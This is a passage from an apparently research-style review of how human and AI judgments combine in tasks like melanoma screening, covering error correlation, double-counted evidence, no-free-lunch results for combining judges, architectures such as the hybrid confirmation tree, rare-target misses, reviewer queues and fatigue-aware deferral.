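| 0.2 | 0.5 | 84.7% | 82.4% | 72–85% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 85.5% | 86.1% | None |

When both correlations rise together, the range in which the tree is the best choice narrows because its upper limit falls. At a kappa of 0.8, the range is less than half a point wide.

If the dermatologists share more mistakes with one another than with the AI, the range also moves down. A 75% accurate AI is then a better third voter than another 80% accurate dermatologist, because the dermatologist would mostly repeat her colleagues' mistakes. If the AI shares more mistakes with the dermatologists than they share with one another, the range disappears, though Berger and colleagues consider this case highly unlikely.

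In five of the six datasets, human–human kappa was higher than human–AI kappa. The median difference ranged from 0.09 for deepfakes to 0.70 for one of the two forecasting datasets. In the other forecasting dataset, the AI was a large language model, and human–human kappa was still higher. The exception was criminal rearrest, where human–AI kappa was higher by 0.03. The AI in that dataset was a simple statistical model that used a defendant's age and number of prior crimes, and people reading the case files may have relied on much the same facts.

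The opinion-leader model assumes that the AI's mistakes are related to the second dermatologist's only through the first dermatologist's. In practice, a blurred photograph can mislead both the AI and the second dermatologist while the first happens to get it right. The model implies that a tiebreaker is right more often than usual when the first person was right and the AI was wrong. But in *Beyond AI advice*, tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, so the tree's figures in the table may be too high.

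### Evidence counted twice

People and AI systems often agree because they have looked at the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Saurabh Amin and colleagues, gives an example in which one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and flags from two independent judges raise it to 83%. But if the AI looks at exactly the signs the doctor looks at and always flags the same patients, its flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will still believe the probability is 83%, an error called correlation neglect.

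Amin and colleagues use a pool of cues to model partial overlap. If the dermatologist has to estimate how deep a melanoma goes, each cue is a noisy indication of its depth. She has some of the cues, the AI has some, and each takes an average. The precision of an average (one divided by its variance) is proportional to the number of cues in it. Her precision is $\tau_H$, the AI's is $\tau_A$, and the precision of what was known before anyone looked is $\tau_0$. The loss is the expected squared error of the final estimate.

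The overlap coefficient, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's cues that the dermatologist already has. What the AI adds for someone who allows for the overlap perfectly has the precision

$$\tilde{\tau} = \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{1/\tau_A - \lambda^2/\tau_H}$$

and the marginal value of the AI's signal is the reduction in loss that this extra precision makes possible:

$$v(A \mid H) = \frac{1}{K} - \frac{1}{K+\tilde{\tau}}$$

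where $K = \tau_0+\tau_H$ is the precision of her estimate without the AI.

The benefit she actually gets is the marginal value minus a penalty for using the signal badly:

$$L_H - \hat{L}_{H\text{-}AI} = v(A \mid H) - \mathbb{E}\left[L(\delta^*, \hat{\delta})\right]$$

The left side is her loss alone minus her loss with the AI. On the right, $\delta^*$ is the best estimate anyone could make from both signals, $\hat{\delta}$ is her estimate, and the penalty is the expected squared distance between them. When the penalty exceeds the marginal value, her loss is higher with the AI than alone.

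Someone who neglects the overlap gives the AI's estimate its full weight $\tau_A$, as if all its cues were new. Her loss is

$$\hat{L}_{H\text{-}AI} = \frac{1}{K+\tau_A} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{(K+\tau_A)^2}$$

The first term is the loss she would have if the evidence didn't overlap, and the second is the cost of the overlap.

Suppose the dermatologist has six cues with a combined precision of 1, and $\tau_0$ is also 1. Without the AI, her loss is 0.500. The AI has three cues, two of which are hers, so $\lambda$ is 2/3 and $\tau_A$ is 0.5. If she used the AI's estimate perfectly, her loss would fall to 0.483, a marginal value of 0.017. But counting the two shared cues twice adds a penalty of 0.024, which makes her loss 0.507, higher than without the AI.

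If the AI had shown her only the cue she lacked, her loss would have fallen to 0.462, a reduction more than twice as large as that from perfect use of its overall estimate. That estimate averages the new cue with two she already had, and even a perfect reasoner can't fully separate them. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss.

### Three patterns as the AI improves

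Now give the AI more cues and keep the overlap at two thirds:

| The AI's cues | Cues she already has | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI, counting twice | Human with AI, perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | **0.500** | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.481** | 0.455 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.500 | **0.400** | 0.449 | 0.400 |

(Expected loss, so lower is better. Bold marks the lowest loss available to someone who counts shared evidence twice.)

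The weak AI makes the human less accurate, the middling AI makes her more accurate, and the strong AI is more accurate without her. With nine cues, the AI has all the information she has, so even if she used its estimate perfectly, she could only match the accuracy of the AI alone.

The thresholds between these regions have closed forms. The AI starts to help when its precision exceeds

$$\tau_{\text{aug}} = K(2\lambda-1)$$

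and it beats the assisted human when its precision exceeds

$$\tau_{\text{auto}} = \frac{q + \sqrt{q^2 + 8\lambda\tau_H K}}{4\lambda}, \qquad q = \tau_H - 2\lambda\tau_0$$

More overlap raises $\tau_{\text{aug}}$ and lowers $\tau_{\text{auto}}$, so it narrows the range between them. The range closes when the overlap reaches

$$\bar{\lambda} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\tau_H}{2K}$$

When $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are both 1, $\bar{\lambda}$ is 0.75, and there are three patterns:

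- **Low overlap, below 0.5.** More than half of what the AI knows is new to the human, so even a weak AI helps. At an overlap of 0.45, assistance is best until the AI is 1.55 times as precise as the human, and then the AI alone is best.
- **Intermediate overlap, from 0.5 to 0.75.** At 0.67, the AI does harm until it is 0.68 times as precise as the human. Assistance is best from there up to 1.10 times, and the AI alone is best above that.
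- **High overlap, above 0.75.** Assistance is never best. The best choice jumps from the human alone to the AI alone as soon as the AI is more precise than she is.

If the human uses the AI's signal perfectly, the two together never do worse than either alone. The only reason to remove the human is therefore that she misuses the signal, and an interface that separated new evidence from old would keep her useful for longer.

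### How much depends on the assumptions

The decomposition into marginal value and penalty holds for squared error and some other losses, such as log loss, but not for the share of yes-or-no answers that are correct. The thresholds also assume that the cues' errors are normally distributed. In a yes-or-no decision, double counting matters only if it changes the answer. If the dermatologist and the AI both lean towards "malignant", counting their shared evidence twice makes her too confident, but she may well have said "malignant" anyway. Double counting is more harmful when the disease is rare, because one piece of evidence should then not be enough for a diagnosis. Kong and colleagues' version for classification has the same three regions, so the pattern doesn't depend on squared error.

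The model also assumes that people know how good the AI is and give it full weight. In the example with three AI cues, someone who discounted the AI as heavily as Kong and colleagues' real users did would have a loss of 0.486, almost as low as with perfect use. Distrust can offset double counting, so training that only raises trust could make decisions worse.

A more doubtful assumption is that overlap stays the same from one AI generation to the next. Amin and colleagues argue that an AI picking up cues at random from a fixed pool will pick up familiar and unfamiliar ones in constant proportion. They acknowledge that overlap changes if the AI gets access to new kinds of data or if people change what they look at. Random pick-up is also questionable, because a system that learns from human writing probably learns first what many people have written down. Overlap would then start high and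 fall.

They also call automation inevitable as AI improves, but this doesn't quite follow from their model of cues. If the AI can only ever access a fraction $f$ of the human's cues, and overlap is fixed at $\lambda$, its precision can't exceed $f\tau_H/\lambda$. At an overlap of 0.45, that maximum is $2.22f$, and the AI needs 1.55 before using it alone is best. It can't reach that level if more than about 30% of the dermatologist's cues are out of its reach, such as how the lesion feels or what the patient tells her.

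Finally, the model does not account for learning. A dermatologist who finds that some of her confident agreements with the AI were wrong might start to discount them, which would raise the automation threshold. Amin and colleagues leave modeling this learning and measuring the overlap coefficient in real settings to future work.

### No rule is safe without joint data

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no sensible rule for combining answers, such as believing whoever is more confident, is safe in general, even if both judges are calibrated. A judge is calibrated if, among the cases the judge gives a 70% chance of cancer, 70% are cancer.

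In the theorem, a collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns the judges' probabilities into a yes or a no. A strategy is reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate judge in every possible setting, which is a very low bar. The theorem states that every reliable strategy always follows a single judge, except when another judge is completely certain or the favoured judge gives a probability of exactly 50%.

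A hypothetical example with 76 lesions shows why. The dermatologist is judge A and the AI is judge B for half of each group below, and they swap roles for the other half.

| Lesions | Truth | Judge A's probability of cancer | Judge B's probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Benign | 30% | 80% |
| 6 | Malignant | 30% | 100% |
| 56 | Malignant | 100% | 80% |

Both judges are calibrated. Of the 20 lesions that either judge rates at 30%, 6 are malignant, and of the 70 that either rates at 80%, 56 are. Each judge alone classifies 66 of the 76 lesions correctly. Following the more confident judge gets only 62 right, because it misclassifies all 14 benign lesions, which one judge rates at 30% and the other at 80%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 55% for those lesions, so it also gets 62 right. Both methods fail on these lesions because a rating of 80%, though right 80% of the time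 overall, is never right when the other judge's rating is 30%.

The general proof works the same way. If a strategy doesn't always follow one judge, then for each judge there is some combination of probabilities at which the strategy disagrees with that judge. Peng and colleagues build a setting in which the strategy is wrong at that combination, and add other cases so that every judge stays calibrated. In that setting, the strategy does worse than this judge and no better than the others. Mixing one such setting for each judge produces a setting in which the strategy does worse than all of them.

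The theorem covers selective automation by confidence and majority votes, including the hybrid confirmation tree. It shows that these methods can fail even when the judges are calibrated, not that they usually do. It applies to yes-or-no decisions scored by accuracy, and Peng and colleagues leave open the case of more than two options. Under squared error, averaging the judges' probabilities is never worse than the worst judge.

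Low error correlation isn't enough to avoid this problem. In the example, the two judges never make the same mistake, and their error correlation is −0.15. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) claims that two judges who are each 80% accurate can gain from confidence-weighted selection if their error correlation is below 0.8, but any such threshold needs further assumptions about how confidence relates to being right.

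A designer needs a record of which answer was right for each combination of human and AI judgments. Anyone who had seen a few lesions rated 30% by one judge and 80% by the other would know to call them benign, and would get all 76 right. Collecting this record requires the human and the AI to judge the same cases independently, using cases whose correct answers are known. This takes many cases. If the two disagree on 29% of lesions, as in the worked example with an 85% accurate AI, a trial of 200 lesions produces about 58 disagreements. That is enough to estimate how often each is right when they disagree to within about 13 percentage points. Splitting the disagreements by confidence leaves fewer in each group.

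Majority voting also provides the guarantee if the judges' errors are known to be independent, but nobody can be sure of that for a person and an AI. The guarantee holds too if one judge decides by default and the other overrides only when completely certain, not just 95% sure.

### How correlated are human and AI errors?

Measurements from image tasks suggest that people and AI systems often make different mistakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four multimodal language models at detecting synthetic legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between a person being right and a model being right was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between two models. If each person and model were 80% accurate, an AI would make 20 mistakes per 100 cases. A person could catch about 11 of them if the correlation were 0.3, and a second AI could catch 4 if it were 0.75.

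Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found something similar with thirteen older image classifiers. All thirteen were more accurate overall than the human annotators, who were right about 82% of the time, but people were more accurate than the classifiers on images where the classifiers had low confidence. Human accuracy rose only slightly with machine confidence (a slope of 0.11, compared with 1.00 for the machines). This is encouraging for selective automation, which works best if people stay accurate on the cases that are hard for the AI. However, the images showed everyday things like cats and trucks, and some of the annotators' errors may have been careless slips, which wouldn't coincide with anyone else's. The classifiers also did worse on the images that people found hard.

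In programming, human and AI errors can even be negatively correlated. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) paired programs so that one could compensate for the other's failures. On one task, when the human-written program failed a test, the language model's program was less likely than usual to fail it. Pairing a human program with a language model's program on that task improved reliability 407-fold, compared with 212-fold for two human programs and 119-fold for two from language models.

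The evidence is less favourable for reasoning and forecasting. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and language models tend to get the same everyday reasoning problems wrong, including pairs of problems that differ by a single word. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) worked out how different human and model errors must be for combined judgments to be more accurate than either the human's or the model's alone, and found that current models don't naturally meet those conditions on several forecasting benchmarks. Prompts meant to make the models err differently from people had little effect. This fits Berger and colleagues' finding that the tree was less accurate at forecasting than the language model alone.

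Replacing the second human with another AI would save labour, but the second AI may add little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. Choosing a model from a different developer does not reliably solve this. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another model family shared as many errors with the original judge as one from the same family did. In a comparison of only six set-ups, replacing the judge's verdicts with those of a second stage gained 10 points where their errors were least alike and 3 points where they were most alike.

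## Which errors does each architecture make, and when do they matter most?

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 lesions, half of them malignant. Its dermatologist and its AI each have 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and their errors are independent. If the clinic treats a lesion as malignant only when both flag it, it misses 180 cancers and raises 20 false alarms. If one flag is enough, it misses 20 cancers and raises 180 false alarms. The dermatologist alone would make 100 errors of each kind. The clinic classifies 800 lesions correctly under all three arrangements, but it misses nine times as many cancers when it requires both flags as when it requires only one.

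### One yes or two

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) analyses this trade-off for organisations that accept or reject projects. A hierarchy accepts a project only if every level approves it, while a polyarchy needs just one approval. The hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects, and the polyarchy accepts more bad ones.

Approval is a hierarchy, because an action goes ahead only if the AI proposes it and a person authorises it. If "yes" means blocking the action, the same arrangement is a polyarchy, because either of them can block it. For example, a bank runs a polyarchy if it freezes any payment that either its AI or a clerk flags as suspicious.

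In the next example, the target is rare, with 100 malignant lesions among 10,000. Every judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and errors are again independent.

| Architecture | Misses | False alarms | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 20 | 990 | 10,000 |
| AI alone | 20 | 990 | 0 |
| AI as advisor | 18 | 865 | 10,000 |
| Both must flag | 36 | 99 | 1,070 |
| Either may flag | 4 | 1,881 | 8,930 |
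| Hybrid confirmation tree | 10 | 277 | 11,814 |

The advisor row uses the average acceptance rates from *Beyond AI advice*, assuming they are the same for malignant and benign lesions. In the "both" and "either" rows, the AI goes first, so the dermatologist looks only at the lesions where her answer can still change the outcome.

The last three rows differ only in what happens when the dermatologist and the AI disagree, as they do on 32 malignant lesions and 1,782 benign ones. The both-must-flag rule clears all of these lesions, the either-may-flag rule flags all of them, and the tree sends them to a second dermatologist, who flags about 26 of the malignant lesions and 178 of the benign ones.

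### What a miss costs

Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost $r$. Leaving out the dermatologists' time, the total costs are

$$\text{Both: } 36r + 99 \qquad \text{Tree: } 10.4r + 277 \qquad \text{Either: } 4r + 1{,}881$$

Both-must-flag is best when a miss is less than about 7 times as bad as a false alarm. The tree is best when a miss is about 7 to 250 times as bad, and either-may-flag is best above that. One judge alone is never best, because the tree produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

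These boundaries come from the numbers of cancers and benign lesions among the disputed lesions. The tree finds 26 more cancers than both-must-flag and raises 178 more false alarms, or about seven for each extra cancer. The disputed lesions that the second dermatologist clears include 6 cancers and 1,604 benign lesions, so flagging those too would add about 250 false alarms for each extra cancer. A clinic only needs to know whether its $r$ is below 7, between 7 and 250, or above 250.

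Flagging nothing is better still if a miss is less than about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. It would therefore be the best policy by accuracy, which weights the two errors equally.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives a general formula for how many yes votes a committee should require. For three members with these error rates, the formula gives majority voting between the same two boundaries. The paper also shows that a committee should require more yes votes as good projects become scarcer. In the clinic, if only 10 of the 10,000 lesions were malignant, the boundaries would rise to about 70 and 2,500. If 1,000 were malignant, they would fall to 0.6 and 23. An architecture that suits a specialist clinic, where many patients have cancer, may therefore be a poor choice for screening the general public.

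### What a reviewer costs

The next table adds a penalty for each human judgement, measured in false alarms. Each cell gives the values of $r$ at which that architecture has the lowest total penalty.

| Cost of one human judgement | Both must flag | AI alone | Tree | Either may flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 to 7 | Never | 7 to 251 | Above 251 |
| 0.05 | 2.4 to 28 | Never | 28 to 228 | Above 228 |
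| 0.1 | 3.2 to 49 | Never | 49 to 206 | Above 206 |
| 0.2 | 4.9 to 42 | 42 to 167 | Never | Above 167 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 to 22 | 22 to 335 | Never | Above 335 |

(Below the lowest figure in each row, it is cheapest to flag nothing. At very high values of $r$, from about 2,000 in the top row and 900 in the bottom one, it is cheapest to flag everything.)

As human judgements become more expensive, the range where the tree is cheapest shrinks from both ends, because the tree needs the most human work. That range disappears once a judgement costs about a fifth as much as a false alarm. A false alarm in this clinic means an unnecessary biopsy, which probably costs far more than five looks at a photograph, so the tree may well still be cheapest there for part of the range. It would do worse in a job where checking a case takes almost as long as dealing with a false alarm. AI as advisor is not the cheapest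 in any row.

Sah and Stiglitz reach a similar conclusion for organisations in general. Higher evaluation costs favour hierarchies and polyarchies over committees, because every committee member evaluates every project. They add that evaluating in sequence can cause delays, which their cost formulas leave out.

The AI alone does well in the lower rows partly because it is as accurate as the dermatologist and its judgements cost nothing. A less accurate AI would do well in a narrower range of conditions.

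### What a flag means when the target is rare

In the rare-disease example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a patient flagged by one judge had a 6.5% chance of being ill, and a patient flagged independently by two judges had an 83.1% chance. The chance rises because the second flag rules out far more healthy patients than ill ones. In a group of 100,000 patients, 100 of them ill, each judge flags 70 ill patients and 999 healthy ones, but only 49 ill patients and 10 healthy ones are flagged by both.

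If a treatment is so risky that doctors want at least a 50% chance that the patient is ill before giving it, only the two judges together can justify it. But together they miss 51 of the 100 ill patients.

The 83.1% chance of illness after two flags would fall to 32% if the two judges' errors had a correlation of just 0.1, both among ill patients and among healthy ones. Both judges would then flag about 51 ill patients and 109 healthy ones. When almost everyone is healthy, even a slight tendency to raise the same false alarms leads to more double flags for healthy patients than for ill ones.

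### People miss more when targets are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The analysis so far has left this out by holding the judges' error rates constant. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the first experiment on the effect, in which the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

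Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening workload, which brought the share of cases with cancer to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but that difference could be due to chance.

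Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the setting changed too. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. But the radiologists may have had less time for each case there.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted their cut-off by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "no target", but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals were no less affected than novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies found larger effects, which can indicate publication bias. The shift was larger when people were told after every trial whether they were right, which seldom happens in a clinic.

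The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that neither having two people search together nor making people respond more slowly helped. Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback did help, but they raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to drifting attention, which would help explain why so many remedies fail.

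An AI with a fixed cut-off gives a lesion the same answer however rare cancer is, but its place in the architecture changes how rare cancer is among the lesions the person sees. In the worked example, 7.5% of the lesions the AI flags are malignant, compared with 0.2% of those it clears. Under either-may-flag, the dermatologist's job is to find the 20 cancers the AI missed among the 8,930 lesions it cleared. Caruso and colleagues found that people's cut-offs moved roughly in proportion to prevalence. On that basis, the gap between 7.5% and 0.2% would shift the dermatologist's cut-off by about 0.4 standard deviations, although few of the experiments tested prevalence below 1%.

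### Setting the AI's cut-off

Suppose the clinic measured its dermatologists' 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on a test set with many cancers. The error rates in Evans and colleagues' study imply that the radiologists' cut-off, in signal detection terms, moved by 0.44 between the laboratory and the clinic. They also imply some loss of discrimination, which Caruso and colleagues did not find in general. The same shift in cut-off would lower the dermatologists' sensitivity to about 66% and raise their specificity to about 96%. The tree would then miss 21 cancers instead of 10 and produce 92 false alarms instead of 277, which is an improvement only if a miss does less harm than about 18 false alarms.

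Retraining people to have a different cut-off is difficult, but changing the AI's is easy. If $s$ is the AI's sensitivity and $h$ is each dermatologist's, the tree's sensitivity is

$$s\left[1-(1-h)^2\right] + (1-s)\,h^2$$

The part in square brackets is the sensitivity of two dermatologists when a flag from either is enough, and $h^2$ is their sensitivity when both must flag. The same formula gives the tree's false alarm rate from the judges' false alarm rates. The tree becomes a polyarchy of two people if the AI flags everything and a hierarchy if it flags nothing. Berger and colleagues point out that moving the AI's threshold can produce any mixture in between.

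The AI's best threshold for flagging a lesion is lower in the tree than when it works alone, and lower still when the dermatologists are reluctant to flag. The tree is a majority vote, so the AI's answer matters only for lesions on which the two dermatologists would disagree. With their original error rates, they disagree on 32% of malignant lesions and 18% of benign ones, so the odds of cancer are 1.8 times as high among disputed lesions as among all lesions. Once the rarity of cancer has made them more reluctant to flag, they disagree on 45% of malignant lesions and 8% of benign ones, which makes the odds 5.8 times as high.

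Suppose the clinic lowers the AI's cut-off until its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 68%. With the cautious dermatologists, the tree then misses 14 cancers and raises 259 false alarms, close to the original 10 and 277. However, the second dermatologist must review about 3,350 lesions instead of 1,350.

A lenient AI can also improve a hierarchy. With the original dermatologists, both-must-flag would miss 24 cancers and raise 317 false alarms, and the dermatologist would look at 3,263 lesions. This amounts to selective automation, in which the AI clears the lesions that look safest and a person decides the rest. If a human judgement counts as 0.1 false alarms, this arrangement has a lower total loss than any in the earlier table when a miss counts as between about 36 and 60 false alarms. The boundaries in that table therefore hold only if the AI's cut-off is fixed.

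Berger and colleagues tried every threshold on their six datasets. The tree offered a wide range of trade-offs between misses and false alarms, while a majority vote of three people gave only one. In each dataset, at least one threshold gave the tree both more correct flags and fewer false alarms than the majority vote. The tree's trade-off curve was similar in shape to the AI's, but again the AI alone did better.

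### When the average hides the worst batch

Expected loss, the average used so far, can hide a small chance of a very bad result. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a way to find the cheapest form of human oversight that lets an AI agent reach a target success rate. A success rate counts every failure the same, so for work in which some failures are much worse than others, they allow an additional limit on risk. They mention two kinds:

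- A chance constraint limits how often a severe result may happen. For a loss $L$, it requires $P(L > b) \le \varepsilon$, where $b$ is the largest tolerable loss and $\varepsilon$ is how often the organisation accepts exceeding it.
- Conditional value at risk is the mean loss in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%.

In the earlier clinic example, a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, and a human judgement as much as 0.2 false alarms. The clinic handles lesions in batches of 10,000. In one batch out of 20, the photographs come from a new camera that cuts the AI's sensitivity from 80% to 20% and affects nothing else.

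| | Ordinary batch | New-camera batch | Mean loss | Mean loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2,990 | 8,990 | **3,290** | 8,990 |
| Tree | 3,680 | 5,607 | 3,776 | **5,607** |

(Losses in false alarms, ignoring random variation within a batch. Bold marks the lower loss.)

The AI alone performs better than the tree on average but does worse in the worst cases. If the new camera supplied more than about 17% of batches, the tree would perform better on average too.

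A chance constraint that allows a loss above 6,000 in at most 1% of batches would rule out the AI alone and permit the tree. But if the new camera supplied only one batch in 200, the AI alone would satisfy the constraint even if it missed every cancer in that batch. Conditional value at risk measures how bad the worst batches are, but it is hard to estimate because a clinic with records of 20 batches has only one from the worst 5%. Such a clinic would do better to test its AI on deliberately difficult photographs than to wait for more bad batches.

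The tree's advantage in the worst cases also depends on the dermatologists staying accurate when the AI fails. If the new camera cuts their sensitivity to 50% as well, the tree misses 65 cancers and its loss is 9,144, slightly more than the loss from using the AI alone.

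## What do workload, fatigue and changes in the AI's accuracy do to the result?

A dermatologist who reviews an AI's uncertain cases can handle only a limited number an hour, and she probably makes more mistakes as she tires. Models that treat her accuracy as constant and her time as unlimited leave out both effects. The omission matters most when the AI gets worse, because she may then have more cases to review.

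### Waiting for a reviewer

Suppose a clinic uses selective automation and 100 lesions arrive each hour. The ones the AI is unsure about go to one dermatologist, who averages two minutes per lesion and so can review 30 an hour. The standard single-server queueing model assumes that lesions arrive at random times and that some reviews take much longer than others. In this model, if $\lambda$ lesions an hour go to review and she can review $\mu$ an hour, the average time from a lesion's arrival to her decision is $1/(\mu-\lambda)$ hours.

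| Lesions sent to review | Share of her time she is busy | Average time to a decision | Decisions that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6 minutes | 0.7% |
| 25% | 83% | 12 minutes | 8% |
| 29% | 97% | 1 hour | 61% |
| 30% or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |

A clinic that sets its confidence threshold for accuracy alone can easily end up in the last row. At a review rate of 35%, the dermatologist falls five lesions further behind every hour. Small differences between AI systems can also determine whether she keeps up. Chatrath and colleagues compared two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, to reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A reviewer who can handle 30 cases an hour could never keep up with the first system. With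 the second, a decision would take two and a half hours on average.

The last column of the table matters when the AI's action can be undone only for a limited time. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, counts human review as ineffective if the average wait is longer than that, and it requires the system to refuse the action when nobody can review it in time. Using the average makes the test lenient. If a booking can be cancelled for 30 minutes, a 25% review rate easily passes the test, but 8% of the decisions still come too late.

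*SARC* also argues that the choice of escalation rule depends on staffing. At a 29% review rate, a second dermatologist would cut the average time from an hour to under three minutes.

### Faster work, longer queues

Waiting time also depends on how much the reviews vary in length. The average wait before a review begins is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+c^2}{2}\cdot S$$

where $\rho$ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, $S$ is the average length of a review, and $c^2$ is the variance of that length divided by the square of its average. The table above assumes that $c^2$ is 1. At a 25% review rate, that gives a wait of 10 minutes. If every review took exactly two minutes, the wait would be 5 minutes, and if $c^2$ were 4, it would be 25.

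*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses this formula to show how an AI can shorten the average task and still make the queue longer. In the paper's example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. A person can check an AI draft in half an hour, but 15% of drafts have an error that the person misses and that later takes more than two hours to repair. The average falls to 51 minutes, while $c^2$ rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the wait rises from 33 minutes to 42. The AI shortens the wait only if tasks arrive so often that someone working by hand would be busy more than 76% of the time.

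The model also predicts that reviewers will check less when they are busy, even if they are perfectly rational. A minute spent on one draft delays every task behind it. The best rule is therefore to check a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above

$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

where $\theta$ is the cost of the delay that extra review time causes, $K$ is the cost of an error that escapes, and $\kappa$ is how quickly checking finds errors. In one illustration, Bartolucci and Vivo make risky drafts more common. The queue lengthens, $\theta$ rises, and the threshold goes from 11% to 33%. A draft with a one-in-four chance of an error would get a check in the first situation and none in the second. These are theoretical results with illustrative numbers, and they come without field data.

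### A reviewer who tires

Fatigue puts another limit on review. As an illustration, assume that the AI is right 80% of the time, that the clinic picks cases for review at random, and that the dermatologist's accuracy is 95% minus 0.3 times the review rate. This curve is made up, not measured. If $x$ is the review rate, total accuracy is

$$0.8(1-x) + x(0.95-0.3x) = 0.8 + 0.15x - 0.3x^2$$

Accuracy peaks at just under 82% when the reviewer checks a quarter of the cases and returns to 80% when she checks half. It would be 65% if she checked them all.

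When total accuracy peaks, she is right on 87.5% of the cases she reviews, well above the AI's accuracy. Giving her more cases would still lower total accuracy, because each extra case makes her slightly less accurate on all the others. A manager who compared only her average accuracy with the AI's would send her too many cases.

The best review rate also depends on the AI's accuracy, falling to 8% if the AI is 90% accurate and rising to 42% if it is 70% accurate. One dermatologist who can review 30 cases an hour couldn't review 42, so with a weak AI the dermatologist's capacity becomes the tighter limit.

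Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, train a system to take fatigue into account. Learning to defer means training a system to choose which cases the AI decides and which go to a person. Their version, FALCON, also keeps count of how many cases the person has already had. It assumes that her accuracy after $n$ cases follows a curve with two phases:

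$$A(n) = \begin{cases} A_0 + (A_{\text{peak}}-A_0)\left(\dfrac{n}{n_{\text{peak}}}\right)^2 & \text{up to } n_{\text{peak}} \\[2ex] A_{\min} + \dfrac{A_{\text{peak}}-A_{\min}}{1+e^{k(n-n_{\text{mid}})}} & \text{after } n_{\text{peak}} \end{cases}$$

Her accuracy rises from $A_0$ to its peak, then declines towards $A_{\min}$, slowly at first and fastest around $n_{\text{mid}}$. The constant $k$ sets how steep the decline is. With values from the middle of the ranges used for one dataset, her accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 90% after about 12 images and then falls towards 45%. The AI is 65% accurate on that dataset, so she becomes less accurate than the AI after about 78 images.

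Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images: everyday objects, colon tissue, collagen fibres in mouse bone, and photographs labelled by emotion. They compared it with four methods that treat human accuracy as constant, and they averaged accuracy over every possible split of the work between human and AI. FALCON beat the best of the other methods by between 0.9 points (colon tissue) and 3 points (everyday objects). On the everyday objects, they also varied how quickly people tired:

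| Simulated fatigue | Best method that ignores fatigue | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Normal | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Rapid | 67.4% | 72.4% |

(Average accuracy when each method trained on the same fatigue pattern it faced in the test.)

Every person in these experiments is simulated. The simulated people get tired in the way FALCON assumes and never recover during a session. Their chance of a mistake depends only on how many images they have seen, so no image is harder for them than another. In the experiment closest to a test on real people, Zhang and colleagues gave the simulated people a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again outperformed the alternatives. The results are good evidence that a system should allow for fatigue when the pattern of fatigue is roughly known,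 but they don't show that anyone can estimate that pattern for an individual dermatologist in a given session.

### Attention in practice

The fall in the radiologists' performance is an example of the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's attention during long periods of monitoring. Reliable automation can make this decline worse, because someone who rarely finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking.

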